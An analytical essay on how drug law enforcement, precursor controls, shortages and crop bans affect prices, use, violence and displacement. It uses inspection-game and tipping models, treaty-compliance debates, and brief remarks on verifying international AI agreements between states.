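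Some of the fall in cocaine prices is compatible with the theory. Sales grew so fast in the early 1980s that they overwhelmed the police, and the average seller's risk may have fallen even as arrests rose. Smugglers and dealers became more efficient. Later, drug markets probably became less violent, which would make cocaine cheaper because compensation for the risk of violence had made up about a third of the price. Prison may also have kept people in the trade, because a criminal record makes it harder to earn a living in other ways. But if the theory is compatible even with a 75 per cent fall in prices, it needs independent evidence that they would have fallen further without enforcement.

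Kuziemko and Levitt compared cocaine prices across cities and years with the severity of punishment. They estimated that tougher punishment between 1985 and 1996 left prices 12 to 14 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, that implies about 6 per cent less cocaine use. They doubted that so small a reduction was worth the cost of an enormous increase in imprisonment. Their analysis is mostly correlational and their price data are poor, so even this small effect is uncertain.

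In 1986 Congress set penalties for crack, the smokable form of cocaine, that treated one gram as severely as 100 grams of powder. If longer sentences raised prices and reduced use, crack use should have fallen more than powder use. *Mandatory minimum sentencing policies and cocaine use in the U.S., 1985–2013* finds a statistically significant fall for powder but not for crack. However, the estimate for crack was a 28 per cent drop in the odds of use, and the study had too few crack users to rule out a sizeable effect.

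In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research on this question. They found that prohibition itself raises drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure increases prices further, even at the level of the trade that police target. The studies they reviewed were few, used very different measures and had serious methodological problems.

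Mejía's (2014) commentary on the review, *Yet another dimension of the ineffectiveness of supply-side interventions*, identifies what may be the worst of these problems. Governments often step up enforcement because a drug market is growing, and prices in a growing market can fall for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Enforcement may then seem useless, or even harmful, when it has slowed the fall. Researchers need changes in enforcement that have nothing to do with the state of the market, and these are rare.

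*The relative effectiveness of law enforcement policies aimed at reducing illegal trade* reports an experiment in which laboratory markets had different rules for confiscation. Where both buyer and seller risked losing the product during a sale, the number of units traded fell by 32 per cent compared with a market without seizures. Confiscation during production reduced trade by 15 per cent. Participants evidently responded to the risk of seizure as the theory predicts, though they stood to lose only laboratory earnings rather than years in prison.

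The theory may therefore be right about incentives even if tougher enforcement achieves little, because many of the costs of illegality begin as soon as dealers face a credible threat of arrest. A dealer cannot sue a supplier who cheats, keep a large stock at the point of sale or install packing machines that police might find. These handicaps make drugs expensive even under modest enforcement, and doubling the number of police does not double the handicaps. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that the United States could have cut its number of drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000 with only modest effects on drug use. They make an exception for small or new markets, where each arrest removes a larger part of the supply. LSD, for instance, became scarce in America around 2001 after a few key producers were imprisoned.

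### What a sudden shortage can do

Some enforcement has had large, quick effects. In mid-1995 the US government moved to cut the supply of precursors, the chemicals that illegal laboratories use to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated this as a natural experiment, tracking the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests before, during and after the disruption. Methamphetamine use had been rising until then, and it fell so suddenly that a change in demand is an unlikely explanation.

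The price tripled and purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines dropped by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly did so within eighteen. Caulkins and Reuter's annual averages understate the shock, showing a price increase of only 59 per cent for 1995.

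Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, which the revenue effect may explain. If use halved while the price tripled, users' total spending rose by about half, and those who stole to pay for the drug needed more money. A shortage can therefore improve public health without reducing crime, because overdoses depend mainly on how much people take, while theft and corruption depend more on how much they spend.

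Precursor controls have worked more than once. According to the editorial *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Cunningham and Liu (2003) found that three American regulations, introduced in 1989, 1995 and 1997, each led to a sharp fall in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states, while a fourth, poorly targeted regulation did not. States later restricted the sale of cold medicines that contain precursors, and did so at different times. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could therefore compare states that had acted with those that had not yet. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. However, the number of laboratories is a poor measure of consumption if most of the drug comes from elsewhere.

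Australia's heroin shortage lasted longer. The price per pure gram rose from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, and was still $1,500 two years later. Overdoses fell by as much as 80 per cent within three months. The events before the shortage suggest why only a minority of seizures affect the market. Officers seized 126 kilograms in Bangkok in January 2000 and about 100 kilograms in Vancouver that September, with no visible effect. But the Vancouver seizure led investigators to a front company in Fiji. In October they dismantled it, seized another 357 kilograms and removed people who knew how to run the route. Traffickers can replace lost heroin at wholesale prices much more easily than they can replace a working smuggling network. Researchers still disagree about whether this operation caused the shortage.

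Even a temporary shortage saves lives, and some of the benefits may continue after it ends. Some users enter treatment and do not return to their old habits. Most people who ever try a drug do so within a narrow range of ages, so a shortage of a few years may mean that some of them never try it. But a shortage may also lead users to share needles more or switch to another drug. Governments also cannot order a shortage the way they can order more arrests. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists several shortages around the world, all temporary, and finds it unclear why those efforts succeeded when others failed.

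The most important recent case is fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid. American deaths from synthetic opioids, most of them from fentanyl, increased more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. The annual rate then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026), Caulkins, Reuter and colleagues argue that a major disruption of supply could explain much of the decline. They draw on American and Canadian government data and users' discussions on Reddit. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker, probably because China tightened its control of precursor chemicals.

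The Canadian data strengthen the argument, because better treatment in the United States would not weaken the fentanyl sold in Canada. The link to China is less certain, and the paper calls it only possible. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists other explanations, including harm reduction and that many of those at highest risk had already died. Several could be true together. Caulkins and Reuter's *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?* puts the fall in opioid deaths at nearly half over two years. If supply was the main cause, a fall that large is a striking exception to drug markets' usual quick recovery.

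### Violence and money

A shortage that makes drugs more valuable also gives criminals more to fight over. Castillo and colleagues studied this in Mexico, where the homicide rate almost tripled between 2005 and 2010. Mexican cartels buy cocaine from Colombia and smuggle it into the United States. In 2006 Colombia shifted its effort from destroying coca crops to intercepting shipments and destroying laboratories. Seizures rose from 127 tonnes in 2006 to 203 tonnes in 2009, and the supply left after seizures fell from 522 to 200 tonnes. Most of the fall must have come from lower production, since seizures rose by only 76 tonnes.

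Mexico began its own crackdown on the cartels at about the same time, which may explain why killings rose as cocaine became scarce. Castillo and colleagues therefore compared individual months between December 2006 and December 2010, after allowing for longer trends. Seizures in Colombia vary widely from month to month, for reasons that probably have little to do with events in Mexico. When seizures were 1 per cent higher, the Mexican homicide rate was about 0.06 to 0.09 per cent higher. The effect was stronger near the American border, and among places with cartels it appeared only where at least two were operating, as one would expect if cartels were fighting each other for more valuable cocaine.

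Castillo and colleagues estimate that the reduced supply explains 10 to 14 per cent of the increase in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009. That is a serious harm, but it implies that most of the increase had other causes. One may be the arrest and killing of cartel leaders. Castillo and Kronick argue that traffickers can sometimes agree to limit violence, but are more tempted to break such agreements when profits are higher. Leaders who expect to be dead or in prison soon also have less reason to keep them.

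Mejía sees a tension between findings like these, which suggest that enforcement causes violence by raising prices, and Pollack and Reuter's review, in which few studies find that enforcement raises prices. The results may differ partly because they concern different kinds of enforcement. A month of heavy seizures creates a sudden shortage before users have had time to adjust, whereas dealers can plan around a lasting increase in arrests. Enforcement can also cause violence without affecting prices, for example when police remove a gang leader and rivals compete for the territory.

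Not all drug enforcement increases crime. Prieger and Kulick cite two systematic reviews in which nearly all studies linked enforcement to more violence. But Kuziemko and Levitt estimated that imprisoning more drug offenders reduced violent and property crime in the United States by 1 to 3 per cent, probably in part because many of those offenders would have committed other crimes. Vanda Felbab-Brown, in another commentary on Pollack and Reuter's review, proposes that police worry less about total supply and concentrate on the most dangerous traffickers, such as those who are especially violent, work with terrorists or corrupt the state. Traffickers would then have a reason to avoid such behaviour, even if they sold as much as before.

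Enforcement also takes most of the money that governments spend on drug problems. Caulkins and Reuter put American spending on drug control at about $40 billion a year in the late 2000s, with roughly three quarters going to enforcement and the rest to prevention and treatment. Enforcement's share was also 75 per cent in the Netherlands in 2003, and in Australia it was 55 per cent of spending on drug-control programmes, although both countries officially prioritise reducing the harm from drugs. If extra enforcement in an established market achieves as little as the price studies suggest, some of that money would probably save more lives if it were spent on treatment, though a government that imprisoned fewer people might spend the savings on something else.

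## Why violations settle above zero

The United States held far more drug prisoners in 2000 than in 1980, yet the drug trade continued. In simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, violations can persist at a steady level even when both enforcers and violators are competent and rational.

Such a level is an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. It need not be good for anyone. On trams, for example, if inspectors never came, many passengers would travel without paying, and the company would lose enough money to make inspections worthwhile. If inspectors boarded every tram, almost everyone would pay, and the company would be wasting most of the inspectors' wages. Inspections and fare dodging therefore tend to settle somewhere in between.

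### The inspection game

The standard model has two players, an inspector and a potential violator, who choose without seeing each other's choice. Complying brings the potential violator nothing. Violating brings a gain of *g* if the inspector stays away and a loss of *P* if the inspector comes. An inspection costs *c* and always catches a violation in time to prevent the harm. The inspector loses *D*, which is larger than *c*, if a violation is missed.

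No predictable pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always came, nobody would violate and the inspections would be wasted. If the inspector then stayed away, violating would become worthwhile, and so would inspecting. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, so some violations occur.

Suppose the inspector inspects with probability *q*. The other player then gains (1 − *q*)*g* − *qP* on average from a violation, which is zero when *q* = *g*/(*g* + *P*). The other player would always violate if *q* were lower than this and never violate if it were higher. Now suppose the other player violates with probability *v*. The inspector loses *vD* on average by not inspecting and *c* by inspecting, so the two options are equally good when *v* = *c*/*D*.

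With *g* = 10, *P* = 40, *c* = 1 and *D* = 20, the inspector inspects 20 per cent of the time and the other player violates 5 per cent of the time. The table compares these rates with those for a doubled penalty and for cheaper inspections.

| | Inspections | Violations | Undetected violations | Inspector's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 20% | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| Penalty doubled to 80 | 11% | 5% | 4.4% | 1 |
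| Inspection cost halved to 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.5 |

Doubling the penalty leaves violations at 5 per cent, because the inspector responds by inspecting less often. Slightly more violations then go undetected, and the extra harm exactly cancels the saving on inspections, so the inspector is no better off. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, halves the number of violations.

This odd result is due to Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught that way, because police respond to speeding. Tsebelis calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and finds it in writing on crime, business regulation and economic sanctions. Rewards for good behaviour fail for the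 same reason as penalties, since the police relax once people behave better. Measures that change the inspectors' incentives, such as making inspections cheaper or missed violations more embarrassing, should therefore reduce violations.

The evidence for this is thin. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. But legislatures tend to raise penalties when crime is rising, so studies of penalties have the same weakness as studies of drug enforcement and prices. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings from mostly British studies and concludes that the severity of penalties may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis defends the original result with two more elaborate models, including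 one in which each side can be unsure of the other's payoffs.

The model also assumes a lot about its players. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the usual solution relies on perfectly rational people who consciously randomise to make an opponent indifferent. Tsebelis argues that players who switch to whatever has worked better will reach the same rates. They might also keep cycling around those rates, with crackdowns followed by lulls, which fairly describes much actual policing.

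### Announcing the inspections in advance

In the inspection game, the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate. If it could commit to inspecting 21 per cent of the time, the other player would lose on average by violating, and so would comply. The inspector would suffer no harm from violations, and its expected loss would be about 0.21, all from inspections, compared with 1 in the original equilibrium. With commitment, a heavier penalty also helps the inspector, because doubling it lowers the required inspection rate to just over 11 per cent.

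Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey a field that began with arms control problems in the 1960s and conclude that leadership applies naturally to it. Tsebelis rejected the idea that moving first would help the police. He argued that if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to patrol less. This is true of police who are free to change their patrol rate, but a commitment removes that freedom.

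Tsebelis also applies the result to economic sanctions, where one country decides whether to break a rule and another then decides whether to punish it. This seems to be a mistake, because if the second country can see the violation and prefers to punish it, the first will expect punishment and comply. When countries defy sanctions year after year, the more likely explanation is that the penalty is smaller than the gain, or that they doubted anyone would impose it.

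Commitment is less effective if the inspector has only a fixed number of visits and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this problem, with the theft of nuclear material as an example. In the simplest case, there are two months, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should come in the first month with probability one third and otherwise in the second. If the inspector commits to this plan, the other side complies in the first month. But one time in three the inspector uses up the visit in that month, and the other side can then violate safely in the second, which it could not do if the inspector might always come back.

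The harder task is to keep inspecting once everyone complies, when inspections find nothing and look like a waste of money. A treaty can help by guaranteeing an agency's budget and its right to inspect, so that governments cannot easily cut inspections after a few years without violations. The agency's staff should also gain nothing by skipping visits.

Deterrence also depends on how often an inspection catches a violation. If a visit catches only half of violations, the inspector in the example has to come 40 per cent of the time, and if it catches fewer than a fifth, even constant inspection will not deter. The catch rate that matters is the one for the route that is easiest to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that any verification system with several parts is roughly as good at detection as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose that part.

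### When violators overwhelm the enforcers

In the inspection game, the inspector can always make another visit, but real enforcers run out of officers, court time or political attention. When they do, each violator makes it slightly safer for others to violate.

Suppose that 100 actors could break a rule, and 5 of them will do so whatever the consequences. The enforcer can punish 10 violators a year and picks them at random if there are more. Violators keep what they gain from violating even if they are punished, but the penalty is five times that gain. When the number of violators, *V*, is above 10, each faces a 10/*V* chance of punishment and an expected penalty of 50/*V* times the gain. The gain therefore exceeds the expected penalty if *V* is above 50.

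| Violators | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty (gain = 1) | Better choice for the other 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | Comply |
| 25 | 40% | 2 | Comply |
| 40 | 25% | 1.25 | Comply |
| 50 | 20% | 1 | Either |
| 60 | 17% | 0.83 | Violate |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | Violate |

If there are 40 violators this year, everyone except the 5 has a reason to stop, and violations fall to 5. If there are 60, the rest have a reason to join in, and violations rise to 100. Both outcomes are stable, even though the actors, the penalty and the enforcer are the same. The tipping point is 50 violations, above which they grow by themselves.

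The enforcer punishes 5 people a year in the orderly outcome and 10 in the lawless one. A large number of punishments may therefore be a sign of weak enforcement. *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department, describes total punishment as an inverted U, small when enforcement is very lenient or very strict and largest in between.

Unlike in the inspection game, heavier penalties can make a large difference here. If the penalty were slightly more than ten times the gain, violating would not pay even with 100 violators, and the lawless outcome would disappear. This is because the inspector cuts back on visits when a heavier penalty makes them less necessary, whereas this enforcer goes on punishing up to 10 violators a year. The effect of penalties may therefore depend more on whether enforcers cut back on enforcement than on how violators think.

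The model also explains why a short, intense effort can have a lasting effect. To bring violations down from 100, the enforcer must be able to punish more than 20 people a year, twice the usual number. Once only 5 violations are left, the old capacity of 10 is plenty. Even a capacity of 2 would keep violations at 5, but the tipping point would then be only 10, so a handful of new violators could reverse the reduction.

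Mark Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) explains how an enforcer can get from the lawless outcome to the orderly one without extra capacity. Al and Bob must each spend $10 to comply with a rule. The penalty is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one of them in each round. If both violate, each has an even chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, so both violate. Now the enforcer announces that, if both violate, it will punish Al. Al complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible target, so Bob complies too, and the enforcer doesn't have to punish anyone.

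The same method works on the 100 actors. The enforcer publishes a list of names and promises to punish the first 10 violators on it. Those near the top are certain to be punished if they violate, so they comply unless they are among the 5 who violate regardless. Everyone further down the list can work this out. Nobody has more than 5 violators ahead of them, so everyone who responds to incentives complies. With a capacity of only 5, however, the plan could fail, because the stubborn violators might use up all the punishments and leave everyone below them safe from punishment.

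Kleiman calls this *dynamic concentration*. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer used computer simulations and found that it could tip a population into compliance with less punishment than random enforcement required, especially if the enforcer gave warnings first. Enforcers can also concentrate on one offence or one place at a time. Kleiman's real-world examples are HOPE, a programme for people on probation, and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina, that involved few arrests. In both, local authorities could find the people they had warned and punish them soon afterwards, which is much harder with smugglers in another country. Concentration also requires people to believe the threat and know where they are on the list.

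### Preventing a market and reversing one

Kleiman developed the idea of overwhelmed enforcers, which he called "enforcement swamping", with drug markets in mind. As Caulkins and Reuter explain, if a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per dealer falls by half. Other forces favour large markets too. Users attract less disapproval when a drug is common, and buyers and sellers no longer struggle to find each other, because almost everyone who might want the drug knows several people who sell it.

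Caulkins and Reuter therefore argue that enforcement is more likely to prevent a mass market than to suppress one. In almost all the models they review, the tipping point is far below the halfway mark of the invented example. Growth may become self-sustaining once use reaches only a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level. The best time to act is thus when a new drug seems hardly worth the trouble, and a government that waits until the drug is clearly a problem may be too late.

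Nationwide reversals are rare. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that China's suppression of opium in the 1950s may be the last one, and the only comparable case they mention is a steep fall in opium production in part of Myanmar between 1998 and 2007. Both involved coercion that no democracy would accept. Police have had more success in cities, where crackdowns have moved dealers off street corners and into private arrangements. This made life better for the neighbours, though it may not have changed drug use much.

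Evidence for the other half of the argument, that early enforcement works, is much harder to find. GHB, ketamine, mescaline and several other drugs never developed markets as large as those for heroin or cocaine. Police may have stopped these markets early, or fewer people may have wanted the drugs. Caulkins and Reuter admit that there is little evidence either way, because markets that never grow get little attention and good data on them are scarce. The case for acting early is therefore mostly theoretical, but policing a market while it is small takes few officers.

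### High compliance and undemanding treaties

Unlike drug dealers, states write the rules that bind them and can refuse to join a treaty. They can therefore keep violations low by agreeing to very little.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that a state's officials normally follow a treaty because they helped to shape it, because reassessing every day whether compliance is worthwhile would take too much effort, and because they feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes think deliberate violation is infrequent. More often, the wording is ambiguous, a government lacks the money or administrators to carry out its promises, or a change that the treaty requires takes years. They therefore recommend clearer rules, practical help and openness, and give punishment little role. They also think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, judged by its purpose.

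Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have measured compliance, and they doubt that anyone could test the lawyers' common claim that nearly all states keep nearly all their obligations. It is unclear, for instance, how many years of Iraqi respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia would offset the invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They add that even perfect compliance can be useless. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

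Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, turn that last point into a general objection. They argue that states may comply without any threat of punishment because they sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They give the example of a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change that a treaty requires its "depth of cooperation".

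In one illustration, two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to reduce it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. At an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the invented payoffs, but the pattern holds wherever the temptation grows in this way.

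Several treaties suggest that states comply more readily when little is required of them. SALT II, a Soviet-American arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so neither side had much reason to cheat. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, so its first limits may have required little extra effort, though this criticism applies less to the stricter rules that followed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and several members built warships over the limits. An Italian and a Japanese cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, which ambiguity in the treaty can hardly explain.

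Rules about oil tankers allow a closer comparison, because the problem stayed the same while the rules changed. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. A new agreement then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Tanks are easier to check than discharges, which supports Chayes and Chayes's emphasis on openness. But port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since detection and punishment improved together, the case doesn't show how much each contributed to compliance.

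Downs and colleagues are less convincing about treaties that contradict their argument. START, a later Soviet-American treaty, cut warheads by about 40 per cent without provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been as deep as they look. This explanation may be right, but a sceptic could dismiss almost any ambitious treaty in the same way. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

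Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what compliance rates prove, and little in *On Compliance* contradicts it. A treaty that requires a 40 per cent reduction and achieves three quarters of it delivers six times the reduction of one that requires 5 per cent and achieves it all, but it looks worse in a table of violations. There is probably no single reason why states violate treaties. Weak administration is a plausible excuse when a government has to control thousands of farmers or factories, but a poor one when its own navy builds an oversized cruiser. When the cause is unclear, offering money and experts is a useful test, because a government that lacks only those should accept the offer and improve its compliance.

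### A few large states, or one disastrous violation

A violation rate of 5 per cent is meaningful for a million tram passengers, but much less so for three or four powerful states that decide whether to cheat perhaps once in a decade, because nobody can learn such a probability from so few decisions. The inspection game also assumes that a penalty follows detection automatically, while a large state can make punishment so costly that others prefer to bargain with it. Proposals for AI often leave the penalty open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection (*q* in the inspection game) and does not specify what response (*P*) would deter a violator.

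Tipping also works differently among a few states. One violation is unlikely to exhaust the inspectors, but it may destroy the other states' reason for restraint, so a single violator could be enough to tip the system. States can also refuse inspection entirely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival states that agree to hold back their AI development and must both pay for monitoring. More monitoring catches cheating sooner, but it can cost so much that one state would prefer no agreement.

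In the same model, deterring a violation takes much less monitoring than reliably stopping one. With the model's example values, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. By the model's formula, reducing that to 5 per cent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which would cut the average time to detect cheating from 31 months to 4. A 32 per cent chance of detection may be adequate if a successful violation does limited damage and the rival calculates carefully, but it is far too low if a single success would be a catastrophe.

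In the inspection game, a more harmful violation should be rarer, because the violation rate is *c*/*D*. If *D* were 20,000 instead of 20, the rate would fall from 5 per cent to 0.005 per cent. But this result assumes that inspections never miss a violation and that violators fear the penalty. The 5 stubborn actors in the tipping model don't fear it, and they keep violating even in the best outcome. A government can tolerate 5 cigarette smugglers whom it catches every year, but if they were releasing a deadly virus, catching them afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

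## How supply moves: new places, substitutes and home production

A crackdown can drive production into another country or lead sellers to switch products, and buyers who can no longer import a forbidden good may learn to make it at home. Researchers call this *displacement*. When a government wipes out a crop or closes a smuggling route, total supply falls only by the amount that is not replaced. The inspection and tipping models leave out displacement because they assume that everyone who might break a rule stays in one place and keeps breaking the same rule.

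### From one country to the next

Costa claimed in a 2008 UNODC paper that the treaties had contained the drug problem, but listed displacement among their unintended consequences. Costa called this the "balloon effect", because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it swell in another. After China suppressed opium in the middle of the twentieth century, production moved to the Golden Triangle, the highlands where Myanmar, Laos and Thailand meet. When Thailand later succeeded in suppressing it too, production shifted to Myanmar. Turkey, Iran and Pakistan cut their crops from the 1970s onward, and production eventually moved to Afghanistan. Cultivation of coca, the source of cocaine, similarly shifted from Peru and Bolivia to Colombia in the late 1990s.

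Costa noted that displacement may come with an overall reduction in supply, which the balloon metaphor misses because squeezing a balloon doesn't change the amount of air inside. Opium production fell overall as it moved out of China. Even the low estimate of Chinese production in 1904, 16,300 tonnes, is nearly twice the 8,870 tonnes of illegal opium produced worldwide in 2007. The new growing regions had not replaced what China gave up, though modern medicine had also removed much of the demand.

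Total illicit opium output roughly doubled between 1998 and 2007, as production shifted from Myanmar to Afghanistan. Costa attributed the Afghan increase mainly to insurgency and the government's loss of control in the south. If that is right, Afghanistan would have grown more opium whatever happened in Myanmar, and much of the apparent displacement was a coincidence.

The world's coca fields shrank from 211,700 hectares in 1990 to 156,900 in 2006, although they had reached 221,300 at one point in between. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts the area in 2024 at a record 385,100 hectares, almost three times the 2014 figure. Cocaine output more than quadrupled in those ten years, to 4,100 tonnes, so each hectare must have yielded at least a third more. Some growing may still be moving between countries. LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation*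 (2026) reports that Peru's crop has shrunk for three years running while Colombia's and Bolivia's have grown. But displacement alone can't explain the near-tripling, because moving a field across a border doesn't add to the total.

How much supply comes back depends on how much of the market other growers hold and how strongly they and users respond to price. Suppose a government removes one tonne from a market. The price rises, growers elsewhere plant more and users buy less, until the two responses together equal the missing tonne. Let *s* be the other growers' share of the market, and suppose a 1 per cent price rise increases their output by *e* per cent and reduces consumption by *d* per cent. The other growers then replace a fraction *se*/(*se* + *d*) of the missing tonne.

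With *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, a crackdown on a minor producer achieves little, because other producers already hold almost the whole market and replace two thirds of the lost supply. If the crackdown hits a country that supplies 80 per cent of the market, the others replace only 29 per cent. The formula holds only for small changes, and *e* grows over time as farmers clear land and find buyers. Still, it suggests that suppressing a dominant producer should reduce total supply more than suppressing a series of small ones, at least for the first few years.

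### The Taliban's opium ban

Afghanistan supplied around 80 per cent of the world's illicit opium when the Taliban outlawed poppy in April 2022, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026). The table gives UNODC's estimates for the last crop before the ban took hold and the next four. The figures for 2023 and the output for 2024 are calculated from percentage changes reported in UN Geneva's *Rise in Afghan opium cultivation reflects economic hardship, despite Taliban ban* (2024) and Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025).

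| Year | Area under poppy (hectares) | Opium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | about 10,800 | about 300 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | about 435 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |
| 2026 | over 43,000 | just under 1,500 |

Other countries replaced little of the opium that Afghanistan stopped producing. Reuters' *UN warns of overdose deaths after Afghan opium production plummets* (2024) reports that world output fell by 75 per cent in 2023 even though Myanmar's rose by 36 per cent. Myanmar then became the largest producer. According to figures in UNODC's *Global Opium Cultivation and Production*, its output doubled between 2020 and 2025 to just over 1,000 tonnes. Even if the ban caused that entire increase, the increase replaced only about a tenth of the 5,900 tonnes lost in Afghanistan. The ban probably caused only part of it, because Myanmar's crop had been growing since 2020. Mishra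 (2025), in *Myanmar*, attributes that growth to war and economic collapse.

Within Afghanistan, poppy growing shifted from the southwest to the northeast, especially Badakhshan, which has resisted the ban. Several people died there in May 2024 when farmers clashed with forces sent to destroy their fields, according to Dawn's *Opium cultivation down 20pc in Afghanistan, UN says* (2025). But the national total stayed very low for three harvests, and in November 2025 UNODC cited the disappearance of poppy from the areas where it was once concentrated as evidence of the ban's "scale and durability", according to the BBC's *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban*.

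A year later the area under poppy had quadrupled. Farmers were hiding small plots among cereals or behind compound walls, and staggering their planting and harvest so that inspectors would miss some of the crop. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) draws on interviews with farmers, who spoke of debt, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Two had gone abroad to grow poppy, one to Pakistan and one to Iran, so some displacement across borders may only now be starting. A Taliban government spokesman, Qani, rejected the new figures, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).

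The ban made growing poppy more profitable for those who defied it. A kilogram of opium cost less than $100 before the ban, $570 in 2025 and $500 in 2026. In 2023 a hectare of poppy brought in about $10,000 and a hectare of wheat just over $770, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov't ban* (2026). At pre-ban prices, the 6,200 tonnes produced in 2022 would have been worth less than $620 million, while the 1,500 tonnes produced in 2026 are worth about $750 million at $500 a kilogram. The crop may therefore be worth more than it was before the ban, although it is about a quarter of the size. Families who obeyed the ban earned none of this money. Euronews reports that UNODC found 85 per cent of those in the northern provinces could not replace their poppy income.

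The rebound is too recent to show whether the ban is failing. UNODC says it cannot yet tell whether the rise is temporary or a resurgence, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). If the rest of the world produced as much opium in 2026 as in 2025, total output was about 3,300 tonnes, less than half the 2022 level. If Afghanistan would otherwise have kept producing its usual 6,000 tonnes a year, the ban has prevented more than 21,000 tonnes over four harvests. Few drug policies have achieved containment on that scale, although traffickers' stocks delayed most of the effect on heroin users and the ban hurt poor farmers.

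### From one drug to another

Heroin users and their suppliers can switch to other drugs. Costa also described this, calling it "substance displacement", and explained why it tends to favour synthetic drugs. Cocaine has to travel from the Andes to North America or Europe, which gives police and customs officers many chances to intercept it, whereas a dealer can make amphetamines in the buyer's neighbourhood. But users can also move away from synthetics, as in Europe in the years before 2008, when cocaine had been displacing amphetamine because it had become easier to get.

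UNODC now sees synthetic drugs as the new business model of organised crime because they are fairly easy to make, hard to detect and unaffected by drought, Dawn reports. UNODC counted 755 new psychoactive substances on the world market in 2024, 118 of which had never appeared before. The UN conventions do not list these substances, and makers often design them to resemble a drug that is listed. The International Drug Policy Consortium notes that the total is the highest on record and takes it as a sign of a thriving, constantly evolving market.

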